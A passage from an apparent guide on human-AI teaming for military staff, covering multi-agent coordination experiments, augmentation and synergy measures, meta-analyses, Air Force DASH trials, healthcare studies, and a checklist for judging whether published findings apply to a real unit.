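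| A group order or booking | One user's request met about half as often as with the coordinator | About twice as often | Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages |

Larger teams did worse partly because many agents did nothing. In the computing task, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. A lead improved results at every team size, but the largest teams still did not reach the coordinator's level.

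The problem in the group orders was timing. Across four models, other agents had sent the user's request to the agent placing the order in at least 94 per cent of cases, but that agent had it in view when it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent. Letting only a lead place orders helped little more than running the same case again. Forcing the agent to read its messages fixed 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed cases. More messages do not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents did better when they could not message each other, because they could still read shared patient notes.

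These results support Richards and Arrington's doubts about simply giving every section an assistant, but they do not show that a headquarters should have only one agent. With the extra booking instructions, the clinic's separate agents handled 95 per cent of urgent cases, more than the coordinator did without them. A single agent is also a single point of failure. If it misreads the bridge report, every section gets the same mistake. A headquarters could keep separate assistants for the sections' own work and use one coordinator to allocate the drone according to the commander's priorities.

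### Applying the findings to people

Neither experiment put people and AI agents in the same team, so the results are only a source of ideas for a mixed staff. Diffusion of responsibility probably carries over best, because psychologists first found it in people, but the size of the effect will probably differ. It could be smaller in a mixed staff because people overhear conversations, worry about their reputations and sometimes step outside their jobs to fix a problem, while the agents in each team were copies of one model and could not see each other's reasoning. It could also be larger, because an officer may hesitate to correct a general and a mixed staff gives everyone one more colleague to rely on.

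A headquarters can test for diffusion of responsibility by planting a fault in an exercise that no one is clearly responsible for catching. For example, the bridge can carry the convoy's ordinary trucks and the fuel plan works, but the fuel tanker is too heavy for the bridge. The headquarters should record who notices, whom they tell and whether anyone changes the plan. If several people notice and nobody acts, adding reviewers is unlikely to help.

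The remedy that worked for the agents takes little enough effort to be worth trying. For each operation, the commander names one officer who checks the whole plan and can stop or change any part of it. Every person and agent receives a one-page specification that sets limits such as the maximum age of a report, the minimum fuel reserve and the heaviest vehicle for each bridge. The checking officer needs a deputy who can take over, and should not also be supervising three agents on a busy night.

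## Measuring whether people and AI do better together

A commander who names an officer to check every plan will want to know whether the plans improve. The answer depends on the comparison. Augmentation means that people with AI perform better than the same people without it, while synergy means that they also beat the AI alone. For any score P on which higher is better,

augmentation = P_together − P_people

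synergy = P_together − max(P_people, P_AI).

Suppose a staff has to judge whether reports are genuine. People alone are right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Augmentation is 69 − 55 = 14 points, and synergy is 69 − 73 = −4 points. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 14 points, and a commander who saw only that figure would not know that the AI was more accurate without the staff.

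Experiments score performance in many ways, such as correct diagnoses, marks out of 20 or minutes to finish. To pool them, researchers use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / S,

where M₁ and M₂ are the groups' average scores and S is their pooled standard deviation. J corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences, and is roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N people in total. If 20 planners with AI average 75 marks, 20 without it average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then J is 0.98 and g is 0.49. The drawback is that g puts speed and accuracy on one scale, although half a standard deviation of speed may be worth much less to a convoy than half a standard deviation of accuracy.

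### Two meta-analyses, two years apart

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, most of which tested older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026) pooled experiments on generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and they will keep adding new papers.

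| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | 370 | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Augmentation (g) | 0.64 (95% CI 0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (95% CI 0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 (95% CI −0.52 to −0.18) |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means that the average result with AI beats about 70 per cent of the results of people alone. A g of −0.35 means that it beats about 36 per cent of the results of the better partner alone. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, people with AI did better than people alone in 85 per cent of the studies in the 2024 analysis.

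Generative AI has therefore not produced synergy on average, perhaps because a better AI also raises the score that the team has to beat. In the 2026 analysis, AI helped people most where it was already better than they were, which was mainly on tasks that involved making a decision. On tasks that involved creating something, people and AI performed about equally well alone. The old estimate of −0.23 lies well inside the new interval, so the figures do not show that synergy has become worse since 2024.

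Teams that divided the labour, for instance by giving people and AI different parts of a task, showed more augmentation (p = 0.005) and more synergy (p = 0.031). Augmentation was also greater when the AI explained its answers (p = 0.002), even though explanations barely protected clinicians from biased AI. These findings could both hold if explanations persuade people to follow the AI more often, which helps them when it is usually right and hurts them when it is wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues treat all these patterns as descriptive. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the labour may differ from the rest in other ways.

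The synergy figure comes from only 171 effects in 54 experiments, because the great majority of the 451 experiments never tested the AI alone. Eight of the 54 were outliers, and without them the loss shrinks to −0.20. Picking the better partner after seeing the scores also makes synergy look slightly worse than it is, because chance tends to inflate the higher score. If people and AI perform equally well, and each mean score has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, the higher mean will be about 0.11 too high on average. That could explain part of the loss, but probably not all of it.

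The augmentation figure may be too high. Smaller experiments reported larger effects, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, and the analysis excluded unpublished studies because it accepted only peer-reviewed papers. The use of AI agents is a lesser concern. A model from a different company rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, though it could not check for papers that the search had missed.

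The bigger problem for a commander is that the results vary widely. The usual measure, I², is 92.9 per cent for augmentation and 93.8 per cent for synergy, so nearly all the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. With an average loss of 0.35, some teams could still achieve synergy while others do far worse than the AI alone.

Practice may account for some of that variation. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the studies behind the 2024 result and attributes its pessimistic finding to experiments designed with too little attention to human learning. Someone who never finds out when the AI was wrong can hardly learn when to overrule it. The argument is plausible, and it implies that a unit should let people practice with the software before measuring synergy.

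### Why the errors have to differ

A team can beat its better member only on cases that the better member gets wrong. In the example of the reports, the staff can add something only where the AI is wrong and they are right. How often that happens depends on the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and rises as people and AI fail on the same reports. If people are wrong with probability e_P and the AI with probability e_A, then

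P(both wrong) = e_P × e_A + ρ × √(e_P(1 − e_P) × e_A(1 − e_A)).

With error rates of 45 and 27 per cent, this gives the following.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Only the people right | Best possible team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 15% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 4% | 77% |
| 0.67 | 27% | 0% | 73% |

In the last row, the people know nothing that the AI doesn't, so training or trust could not lift the team above 73 per cent. Even in the first row, the team has to pick the right answer when the staff and the AI disagree. With unrelated errors, they disagree on 48 per cent of reports. A team score of 69 per cent means that the staff settled about 60 per cent of those disagreements correctly, whereas always siding with the AI would have settled 69 per cent correctly.

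In *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) try to prove how different two partners' errors must be for the pair to beat its better member. They argue that if the errors are correlated above a certain threshold, no rule that combines the partners' answers using each one's confidence can do so. They tested this on 4,000 pairings of a person with an image-recognition model. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 points over their better member, while the others gained 0.3, which could be chance. Pairs also gained more (5.8 points against 2.1) when one partner's confidence was a much better guide to accuracy than the other's.

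The general point is sound, but a unit should not use Guo and colleagues' formula for the threshold, which they say is exact only when both partners are close to 50 per cent accuracy. For two partners who are each 80 per cent accurate, it gives a correlation of 3.2, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. Their proof also leaves out discussion in which the partners arrive at an answer that neither had at the start. For example, a planner who combines half of the system's route with a ford that only the planner knows about could do better than the bounds allow.

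An intelligence officer who wants to improve on the system's route should therefore look at the drone's camera instead of rereading the report the system used.

### What healthcare adds

Liu and colleagues pooled 52 studies of people and AI working together in healthcare. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026), AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but teams outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other. This suggests a risk for the planning cell, whose drafting system gives the planner finished options.

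In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, physicians alone scored 28.97 on average over five cases, the AI alone 33.80, and physicians with the AI 33.62. Augmentation, the gain over physicians alone, was 4.65 marks. Synergy, the gain over the AI alone, was −0.18, which is practically zero. The paper reports a 116.1 per cent improvement over physicians alone, but the increase from 28.97 to 33.62 is 16 per cent. The comparison with the AI alone is also weak because the AI contributed only five answers.

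The other experiment found clear synergy. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, physicians in an intensive care unit edited AI drafts of explanations about end-of-life care, and 30 healthcare professionals rated their medical validity. An estimated 85.4 per cent of the edited drafts scored 4 or more, against 64.6 per cent of the explanations that physicians wrote alone and 53.3 per cent of the unedited AI drafts. Writing may suit this arrangement because a physician can correct one wrong sentence and keep the rest. However, the raters judged texts about scenarios at a single hospital, and their ratings do not show whether better explanations improve end-of-life care.

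Few healthcare studies measure effects on patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance on a task. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore call for trials in real workflows at several hospitals, with safety and errors among the main outcomes.

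### The experiments at Nellis

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, is the best-known attempt to compare people and AI at command and control tasks. In each two-week round, software developers build tools alongside air battle managers at an unclassified Las Vegas site run by a unit from Nellis. The table shows which results the Air Force has made public.

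| Round | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 (2025): decide which actions are possible | Baseline, no figures | Errors on par with people's | Decisions seven times faster |
| DASH 2 (2025): match weapons to targets | 3 plans in 16 minutes | 10 plans in 8 seconds | No figures |
| DASH 3 (2025): draft courses of action | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable for the best tool | No figures |
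| MASH (2026): all three tasks linked | No figures | No figures | Faster, no figures |

The third row has attracted the most attention. DVIDS, the US military's media service, presents it as evidence that AI improves both the speed and the quality of decisions. The figures only allow a comparison between AI alone and people alone, in which AI scored 49 points higher. Measuring augmentation or synergy requires a score for people working with the tools, which is missing even though people did work with them. One lieutenant called some of the drafts "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on.

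The missing score could easily be lower than the 97 per cent the AI achieves alone. Synergy cannot exceed 3 points, but the loss could be much larger. If planners replaced one in ten of the tool's options with their own, without knowing which were bad, the share of viable options would fall to 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 48 = 92 per cent. Planners who could spot the bad options would do better, but nobody has reported whether they can.

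The comparison also favours the machine because the 97 per cent is for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent is for the people as a whole. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). People and tools received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the company behind the best tool had standardised all the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance for its software. The people had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, and were deliberately put under stress. They worked on unclassified imitations of the networks they knew, and some forgot or misremembered the briefing.

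So the 97 per cent measures the software plus the work of the people who prepared its data. In a real command post, somebody would have to redo that work whenever the data changed, and the minute the tool needs does not include it. Giving the human planners the same tidy data would have shown how much of the 49 points came from the preparation. Drafting is also only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. If every step were 97 per cent reliable and errors were independent, only 67 per cent of plans would pass all 13 without an error (0.97¹³).

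DASH 1 came closest to measuring augmentation. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the new software, which they used to make decisions in a seventh of the time on average. Because everyone worked without the software first, practice or an easier second scenario may explain some of the gain. The error rate in the announcement is for the software's answers, not the team's decisions.

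DASH 2 shows how much the choice of measure matters. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software was about 400 times faster per plan. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* compares 10 seconds with 16 minutes, which is 96 times faster. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Ohlund as saying 16 times. None of these figures includes the time a person needs to check a plan. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 per problem from each supplier, and a planner who spent only ten seconds on each solution would need about 50 minutes to check one supplier's solutions to one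 problem.

Some of those solutions were wrong. In one case only 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that the errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. Subtle errors are the hardest to find, so his conclusion depends on how many of them people catch, which the Air Force has not published.

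The 2026 rounds widened the tests but did not fill this gap. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes how MASH linked tools for all three tasks through shared software. This is more realistic, because a wrong answer from the first tool now spoils the work of the next two. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports faster decisions. In a later DASH round, a Space Force officer led a joint crew and researchers collected data on workload, but Executive Gov gives no accuracy results. In *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*, Air Force research psychologist Elizabeth Frost told the Dayton Daily News that teams will outperform any person or machine working independently. The published figures are not enough to confirm or refute this prediction of synergy.

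### A test for the planning cell

A headquarters can test whether people and AI do better together with a set of convoy problems and a checklist, written in advance, of what makes each plan viable. Before it tests any team, it should have people and the AI solve the same 100 problems separately. If the people are right and the AI is wrong on only two problems, choosing between their answers can raise accuracy by at most two percentage points over the AI alone, and the case for involving people has to rest on something other than average accuracy.

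The full test has four conditions.

| Condition | Who does what | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | The planner and intelligence officer draft by hand | The baseline for augmentation |
| AI alone | The system's top option goes forward unchanged | The other baseline for synergy |
| Together, in sequence | The system drafts, and the planner checks and edits | Whether the planned arrangement works |
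| Together, with divided work | The planner picks the roads, and the system checks report ages, timings and fuel | Whether a different structure works better |

Trials often leave out the second condition, as the Swedish mammography trial did. The fourth condition matters because if a trial tests only one arrangement and gets a poor result, we can't tell whether the AI or the arrangement caused it. Dividing the work is a sensible choice for the fourth condition, given the 2026 meta-analysis, but a cell could instead have the planner and the system draft routes at the same time and compare them.

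Crews should first practise with the system and learn how its drafts turned out. Each crew then works in all three conditions that involve people, in an order that varies between crews, and never sees the same problem twice. Each problem appears equally often in every condition. Everyone receives the same prepared data, and the measured time includes any preparation that the cell would have to repeat in an operation.

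The planner has 20 minutes for half of the problems and five minutes for the rest. An unfinished plan counts as not viable, since a convoy cannot leave with half a route. The five-minute limit will show whether the planner still checks the draft with hardly enough time to read it.

A quarter of the problems contain a failure: a stale report, a wrong weight limit for a bridge, a false sighting planted by an enemy, or a system that stops responding halfway through. The false sighting should reach the people as well as the system, because an enemy would try to deceive both. The headquarters must report the results for these problems separately from the normal ones, because otherwise it could make either side win by changing how many failures it injects.

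The outcome measures are whether the plan was viable at the deadline, how serious any error was, and how long the plan took. Raters should not know which condition produced it. The process measures explain the outcome:

- when each warning reached the person who could act on it, and whether that person acted;
- how many of the system's errors people corrected, and how many of its correct answers they spoiled;
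- how heavy a workload each member reported.

If the team does worse than the AI alone, the second of these shows whether people missed errors or introduced them, and the two problems need different solutions.

The headquarters would also need about 185 plans in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the augmentation in the opening example (69 per cent against 55). For the same chance of detecting the loss of synergy (69 per cent against 73), it would need about 2,000 in each. Using the same problems in every condition reduces these numbers somewhat, but plans by the same crew resemble each other, which increases them. A single cell can therefore test whether AI helps its people, but it will have to pool results with other cells to test whether its people help the AI. It should also decide beforehand how large a loss it would accept, so that nobody can pick the limit to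 suit the result.

### When oversight is worth a lower average

Suppose the pooled results show that people make the AI's plans slightly worse. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should then take part, apart from ethical and legal reasons. One answer is that people may prevent the worst errors, which an average counts the same as minor ones. In the invented figures below, human checking doubles the number of unsound plans but prevents most of the disasters, such as sending a loaded convoy over a bridge that cannot bear it.

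| Per 1,000 plans | AI alone | With a planner checking |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 970 | 940 |
| Ordinary errors, such as a needless detour | 25 | 59 |
| Disasters | 5 | 1 |

Checking adds 34 ordinary errors and prevents four disasters, so it is worth keeping if one disaster is more than 8.5 times (34 / 4) as bad as an ordinary error. That condition is easily met when an ordinary error causes a detour and a disaster kills people.

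The result depends heavily on how common disasters are. No practical test will include enough naturally occurring disasters to count, so the headquarters has to multiply the catch rate for injected failures, here 80 per cent, by an estimate of how often such failures occur. If the AI alone would cause one disaster per 1,000 plans instead of five, and the total numbers of unsound plans stayed the same, a disaster would have to be nearly 40 times as bad as an ordinary error to justify the check. If the planner catches none of the injected failures, no estimate can justify the check on these grounds.

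The average also leaves out the nights when the system is down or an enemy has learned to deceive it. People who still take part in the planning are more likely to cope with both.

Gonzalez and colleagues give a separate reason to involve a person, which is that an AI system cannot bear responsibility. However accurate the system becomes, a person has to answer for the decision. But if that person signs the plan without time to read it, the signature gives others someone to blame and does not make the convoy safer. If law or policy requires a person to approve each plan, the headquarters should set the deadline so that the person has time to check it.

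Oversight need not add as many errors as it does in the table. Most of the added errors come from planners who rewrite sound drafts, so the cell could have planners stop a plan only for a short list of serious reasons, such as a stale report or an overloaded bridge, and otherwise leave it unchanged. The cell should test this third team structure against the other two before adopting it.

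## Judging whether published findings apply to a real unit

A cell that cannot collect hundreds of its own test plans has to rely partly on other people's experiments. A search for "human-AI team" will find plenty, but many have little in common with a command post. In the 54 studies that Hughes and Habli sorted into types, the most common goal was to win a game (20 studies). Some studies had several people or several AI systems, but none had both, so none resembled a headquarters where each section has its own assistant.

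### What the label hides

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, checked how much a reader can learn about a study from the label "team". They collected 419 records of papers on human-AI teams and related collaboration, and chose 86 to read in full. From their titles and abstracts, 74 of the 86 looked like core studies, which report direct evidence about an identifiable arrangement of people and AI. After full reading, only 38 of the 74 still counted as core. Sixteen of the others helped explain a mechanism without providing that kind of evidence, 12 were background or theory, and eight did not make clear who worked with whom. Four of the 12 papers that had looked marginal turned out to be core.

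Team vocabulary did not reliably distinguish papers about one person with one AI from papers about several people working as peers. Of the 27 papers in the first group, 14 used terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination" for their outcomes, as did 20 of the 23 in the second. Shi and colleagues contrast the Zurich study of intensive care teams with an experiment in which endoscopists used AI support to judge videos of growths. Both concern AI in clinical work, but the endoscopy experiment shows only how a doctor uses advice, not whether a nurse will tell the doctor what a machine is doing.

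Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. This is a serious omission for a command post, because access to the output determines whether the intelligence officer can spot an old report or has to wait for the planner to mention it.

Shi and colleagues chose the 86 papers to cover six kinds of arrangement, including ones where they expected misleading comparisons, so these shares do not show that half of all human-AI team studies are mislabelled. The classification also required judgement. When two coders independently classified the same paper's arrangement, they agreed in only 16 of 31 comparisons, and a lead researcher settled the final labels.

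In the audit, Shi and colleagues gave two language models the titles and any available abstracts of 86 papers, and ran each model twice. All four runs agreed on the arrangement in 59 papers, but their shared answer differed from the final label in 20 of those. The models had abstracts for only 40 of the 86 papers, so this result is better evidence against judging papers by their abstracts than against the models. A staff officer who uses AI to search the literature should have it read the full text and quote the passage that describes who worked with whom.

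### From the people to the result

Shi and colleagues propose reading each study as a chain that starts with the people and ends with the outcome. The right-hand column below shows that chain for the planning cell.

| Link | What to find out | Planning cell |
|---|---|---|
| Human arrangement | Who works with whom, and who is in charge | Four people, with the commander deciding |
| AI role | What the system does | Drafts routes |
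| Coupling | Who sees and controls the output, and who answers for the result | The planner sees and edits it, and the commander answers for the plan |
| Team process | What people can then do together | The planner passes on doubts, and the others question them |
| Outcome | What the study measures, and for whom | Whether the cell has a viable plan by the deadline |

A change in one link can alter the rest. If the drafts appear on a shared screen, the intelligence officer can object to an old report immediately. If a higher headquarters also logs every draft the planner rejects, the system becomes a way to monitor the planner, who may then accept doubtful routes to avoid explaining a rejection. A finding from one of these cases may not hold in the others, even though the software is the same.

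A study can measure outcomes for a person, a team, a workflow or an institution, such as one doctor's accuracy, whether a team's members speak up, how smoothly a ward hands over patients, or whether a hospital can hold someone accountable. Trust is especially easy to misread because an officer's trust in the drafting system is different from trust in the planner or in the headquarters that bought the system.

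Before anyone combines findings from several studies, Shi and colleagues would require three things:

1. The people in the studies stand in a comparable relation to each other.
2. The papers report the coupling and the team process that the claim depends on.
3. The outcomes are at the same level.

To judge whether a finding applies to a real unit, a reader needs to know who in the study had authority over the AI's output, who saw it, what expertise people had, how long they worked together, and what was at stake. A study that doesn't match the unit on these points may still explain how something works, but it should not be averaged with studies that do. This check is sensible, and it also applies when a commander reads pooled effect sizes. However, nobody has yet shown that grouping studies this way explains why their results differ. Applying the check strictly would also leave fewer studies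 in each group, making the averages less precise.

### Which settings and outcomes researchers have studied

Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, reviewed 104 empirical studies published between January 2015 and August 2025. The largest group, at 22 per cent, was not aimed at any particular industry. Gaming and entertainment made up 19 per cent, aviation, military and defence together 12 per cent, emergency response 11 per cent, and healthcare 9 per cent.

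| Main subject | Studies |
|---|---|
| Performance | 24 |
| Trust | 15 |
| Explanations and transparency | 13 |
| Decision-making | 11 |
| Team processes | 10 |
| Perceptions of the AI | 10 |
| Communication | 8 |
| Autonomy | 8 |
| Ethics | 5 |

These figures are a better guide to what interests researchers than to how much sound evidence exists. The reviewers classified studies by the setting of the task or its intended use, so an experiment with students flying a simulated drone can count as military. Their definition of performance includes how effective people thought the team was. They did not formally assess the quality of the studies, because the methods varied so much.

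Healthcare has more studies, but few of them measure what happens to patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, of which 88 were about diagnosis. In all 73 diagnostic studies with measurable outcomes, the main measure was a result of the reading task, such as accuracy, time or agreement between readers. Only four of the 26 treatment studies measured results for patients, such as asthma attacks or deaths. Only 11 of the 140 studies focused on how to introduce AI into an organisation.

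The same review counts 121 of the 140 studies as positive, but a study could count as positive because users accepted the system, and only 86 studies compared people with and without AI, so the count is not a success rate. Even a real gain in accuracy may not help the patient. If an AI system detects sepsis an hour earlier but no nurse is free to give the antibiotics, the patient's outcome does not change. Similarly, a command post needs to know whether convoys arrive safely, as well as how experts rate the plans.

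### Four gaps between the laboratory and the unit

Even a study of the right kind of team may differ from a real unit in ways that bias its results. Most obviously, students or other novices often stand in for professionals. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people follow AI advice only when it is right, and 20 of them used novices. Novices have more room to improve, so such studies may exaggerate how much AI will help experienced staff. They may also exaggerate how often experienced staff will accept wrong advice. The healthcare reviewers suspect both patterns but treat them as a hypothesis. What helps novices may sometimes even hinder experts. In a robotics experiment described by Kargarnovin and colleagues, explanations improved novices' performance but slowed experts down. Students in a laboratory also seldom have a superior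 who can damage their careers, so studies of them probably understate how often juniors in a real unit stay silent.

Another problem is that a person may have played the part of the AI. In the "Wizard of Oz" technique, someone secretly operates a machine that participants believe is autonomous. This lets researchers test abilities that no available machine has, but *Researching interactions between humans and machines* warns that it can create false expectations of what machines can do, and that it partly turns the exchange into one between people. A hidden operator may understand a garbled message or notice that a teammate is overloaded, which makes the supposed AI look better than a real one. A strict script can make it look worse, as when an experimenter imitates the limited vocabulary of the synthetic drone pilot. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot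 Team Behaviors* used an operator who followed preset rules in full view of the participants, and acknowledges that a real robot might have behaved differently.

The disguise can also fail. If half the participants realise that the supposed machine is a person and act accordingly, the experiment will show only about half the true effect of believing that a teammate is a machine. A finding of "no difference" may then mean only that the disguise did not work.

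Most experimental teams are also new. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* cites a review of 96 studies of people and robots, only five of which had each user interact with the robot more than once. New teams have not learned where the system makes mistakes or how their colleagues use it, so a short study may understate what a practised team can achieve. It may also understate complacency, because people watch an unfamiliar machine closely, and skill loss, because skills take longer than an afternoon to fade. In simulated rescues described by Kargarnovin and colleagues, participants used the autonomous mode more as they became familiar with it.

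Longer exposure solves only this problem. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American military cadets worked with a robot or a human adviser for three months in a command and control simulation. They then faced a dilemma about whether to sacrifice soldiers or civilians. After hearing their adviser's recommendation, 20 of the 41 with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answers. This is rare evidence about advice from a familiar machine, but the participants were students, and the study mainly measured their moral judgement, not how well they commanded. No group answered twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway.

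Finally, much of the research used older AI. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations* reports that crews with synthetic members had weaker shared awareness, and attributes this to those members' failure to anticipate and coordinate, especially when something unexpected happened. Such studies may exaggerate how badly a current language model would communicate, but they may also understate automation bias, because people tend to check a system less when it is rarely wrong.

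A newer version of an AI can be more accurate and still make the team perform worse. Kargarnovin and colleagues describe experiments in which this happened because updates disrupted what users had learned about the AI's behaviour. The drafting system in the training example made 17 errors in 200 drafts, eight of them on unusual routes. A planner who has learned to check every unusual route would catch those eight and miss the other nine. If an update reduced the total to 14 errors, with only two on unusual routes, a planner who still checked only unusual routes would miss 12.

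An imperfect study can still be useful if the direction of its bias is known. In the Pakistani diagnosis trial, planted errors lowered scores even among physicians who had AI training and over 12 minutes per case. Staff with less training or less time will probably do no better, so a hospital can take the result seriously even though the trial used written cases. However, a large gain among novices may shrink among experienced staff, so a unit should measure it again before relying on it.

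### A checklist applied to two studies

The questions below combine Shi and colleagues' check with the four gaps. The answers compare the West Point experiment on aircraft identification with the planning cell, and the Swedish mammography trial with another breast screening clinic.

| Question | West Point experiment, for the planning cell | Swedish trial, for another clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Who works with whom, and who can overrule the AI? | Each cadet works alone and can reject the advice | One or two radiologists read each image, with meetings for difficult cases, and radiologists decide |
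| Who sees the AI's output? | The cadet | The radiologists, who see the score before reading |
| Who took part? | Cadets, not staff officers | Sixteen radiologists, mostly with over five years' screening experience |
| Was the AI real and current? | No, the advice was randomly right or wrong | Real, but newer versions now exist |
| How long did people use it? | A few short rounds | The trial enrolled women for about 20 months |
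| What could a mistake cost? | Nothing outside the experiment | A missed cancer |
| What did the study measure? | One person's identification of aircraft | Cancers found and missed, false alarms and radiologists' workload |

How the people in a study were organized and which outcome was measured matter most. If either differs from the unit's own, the result is an idea to test and can't be used to predict how large an effect the unit will see.

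The West Point experiment differs on both counts, although its participants were future army officers. The cell cannot use it to estimate how often a planner will accept a bad route, and the pressure to agree is probably stronger in the cell than it was in the experiment. The results are still a good reason for the cell to test whether its officers rely on a system just because someone describes it as well tested.

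The Swedish trial is a much better guide for another breast clinic, which mainly has to check its software version and its radiologists' experience. For an intensive care ward, the trial fails on the first question, because reading a mammogram does not require several people to coordinate around a patient whose condition is changing. The much smaller Zurich simulation is more relevant if the ward wants to know who speaks up at the bedside.

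A unit that finds no close match should give more weight to its own tests. It should also record the answers to all seven questions with its results, so that other units can judge whether the findings apply to them. Most of the papers in the audit did not state who could see the AI's output, although doing so takes only one sentence.
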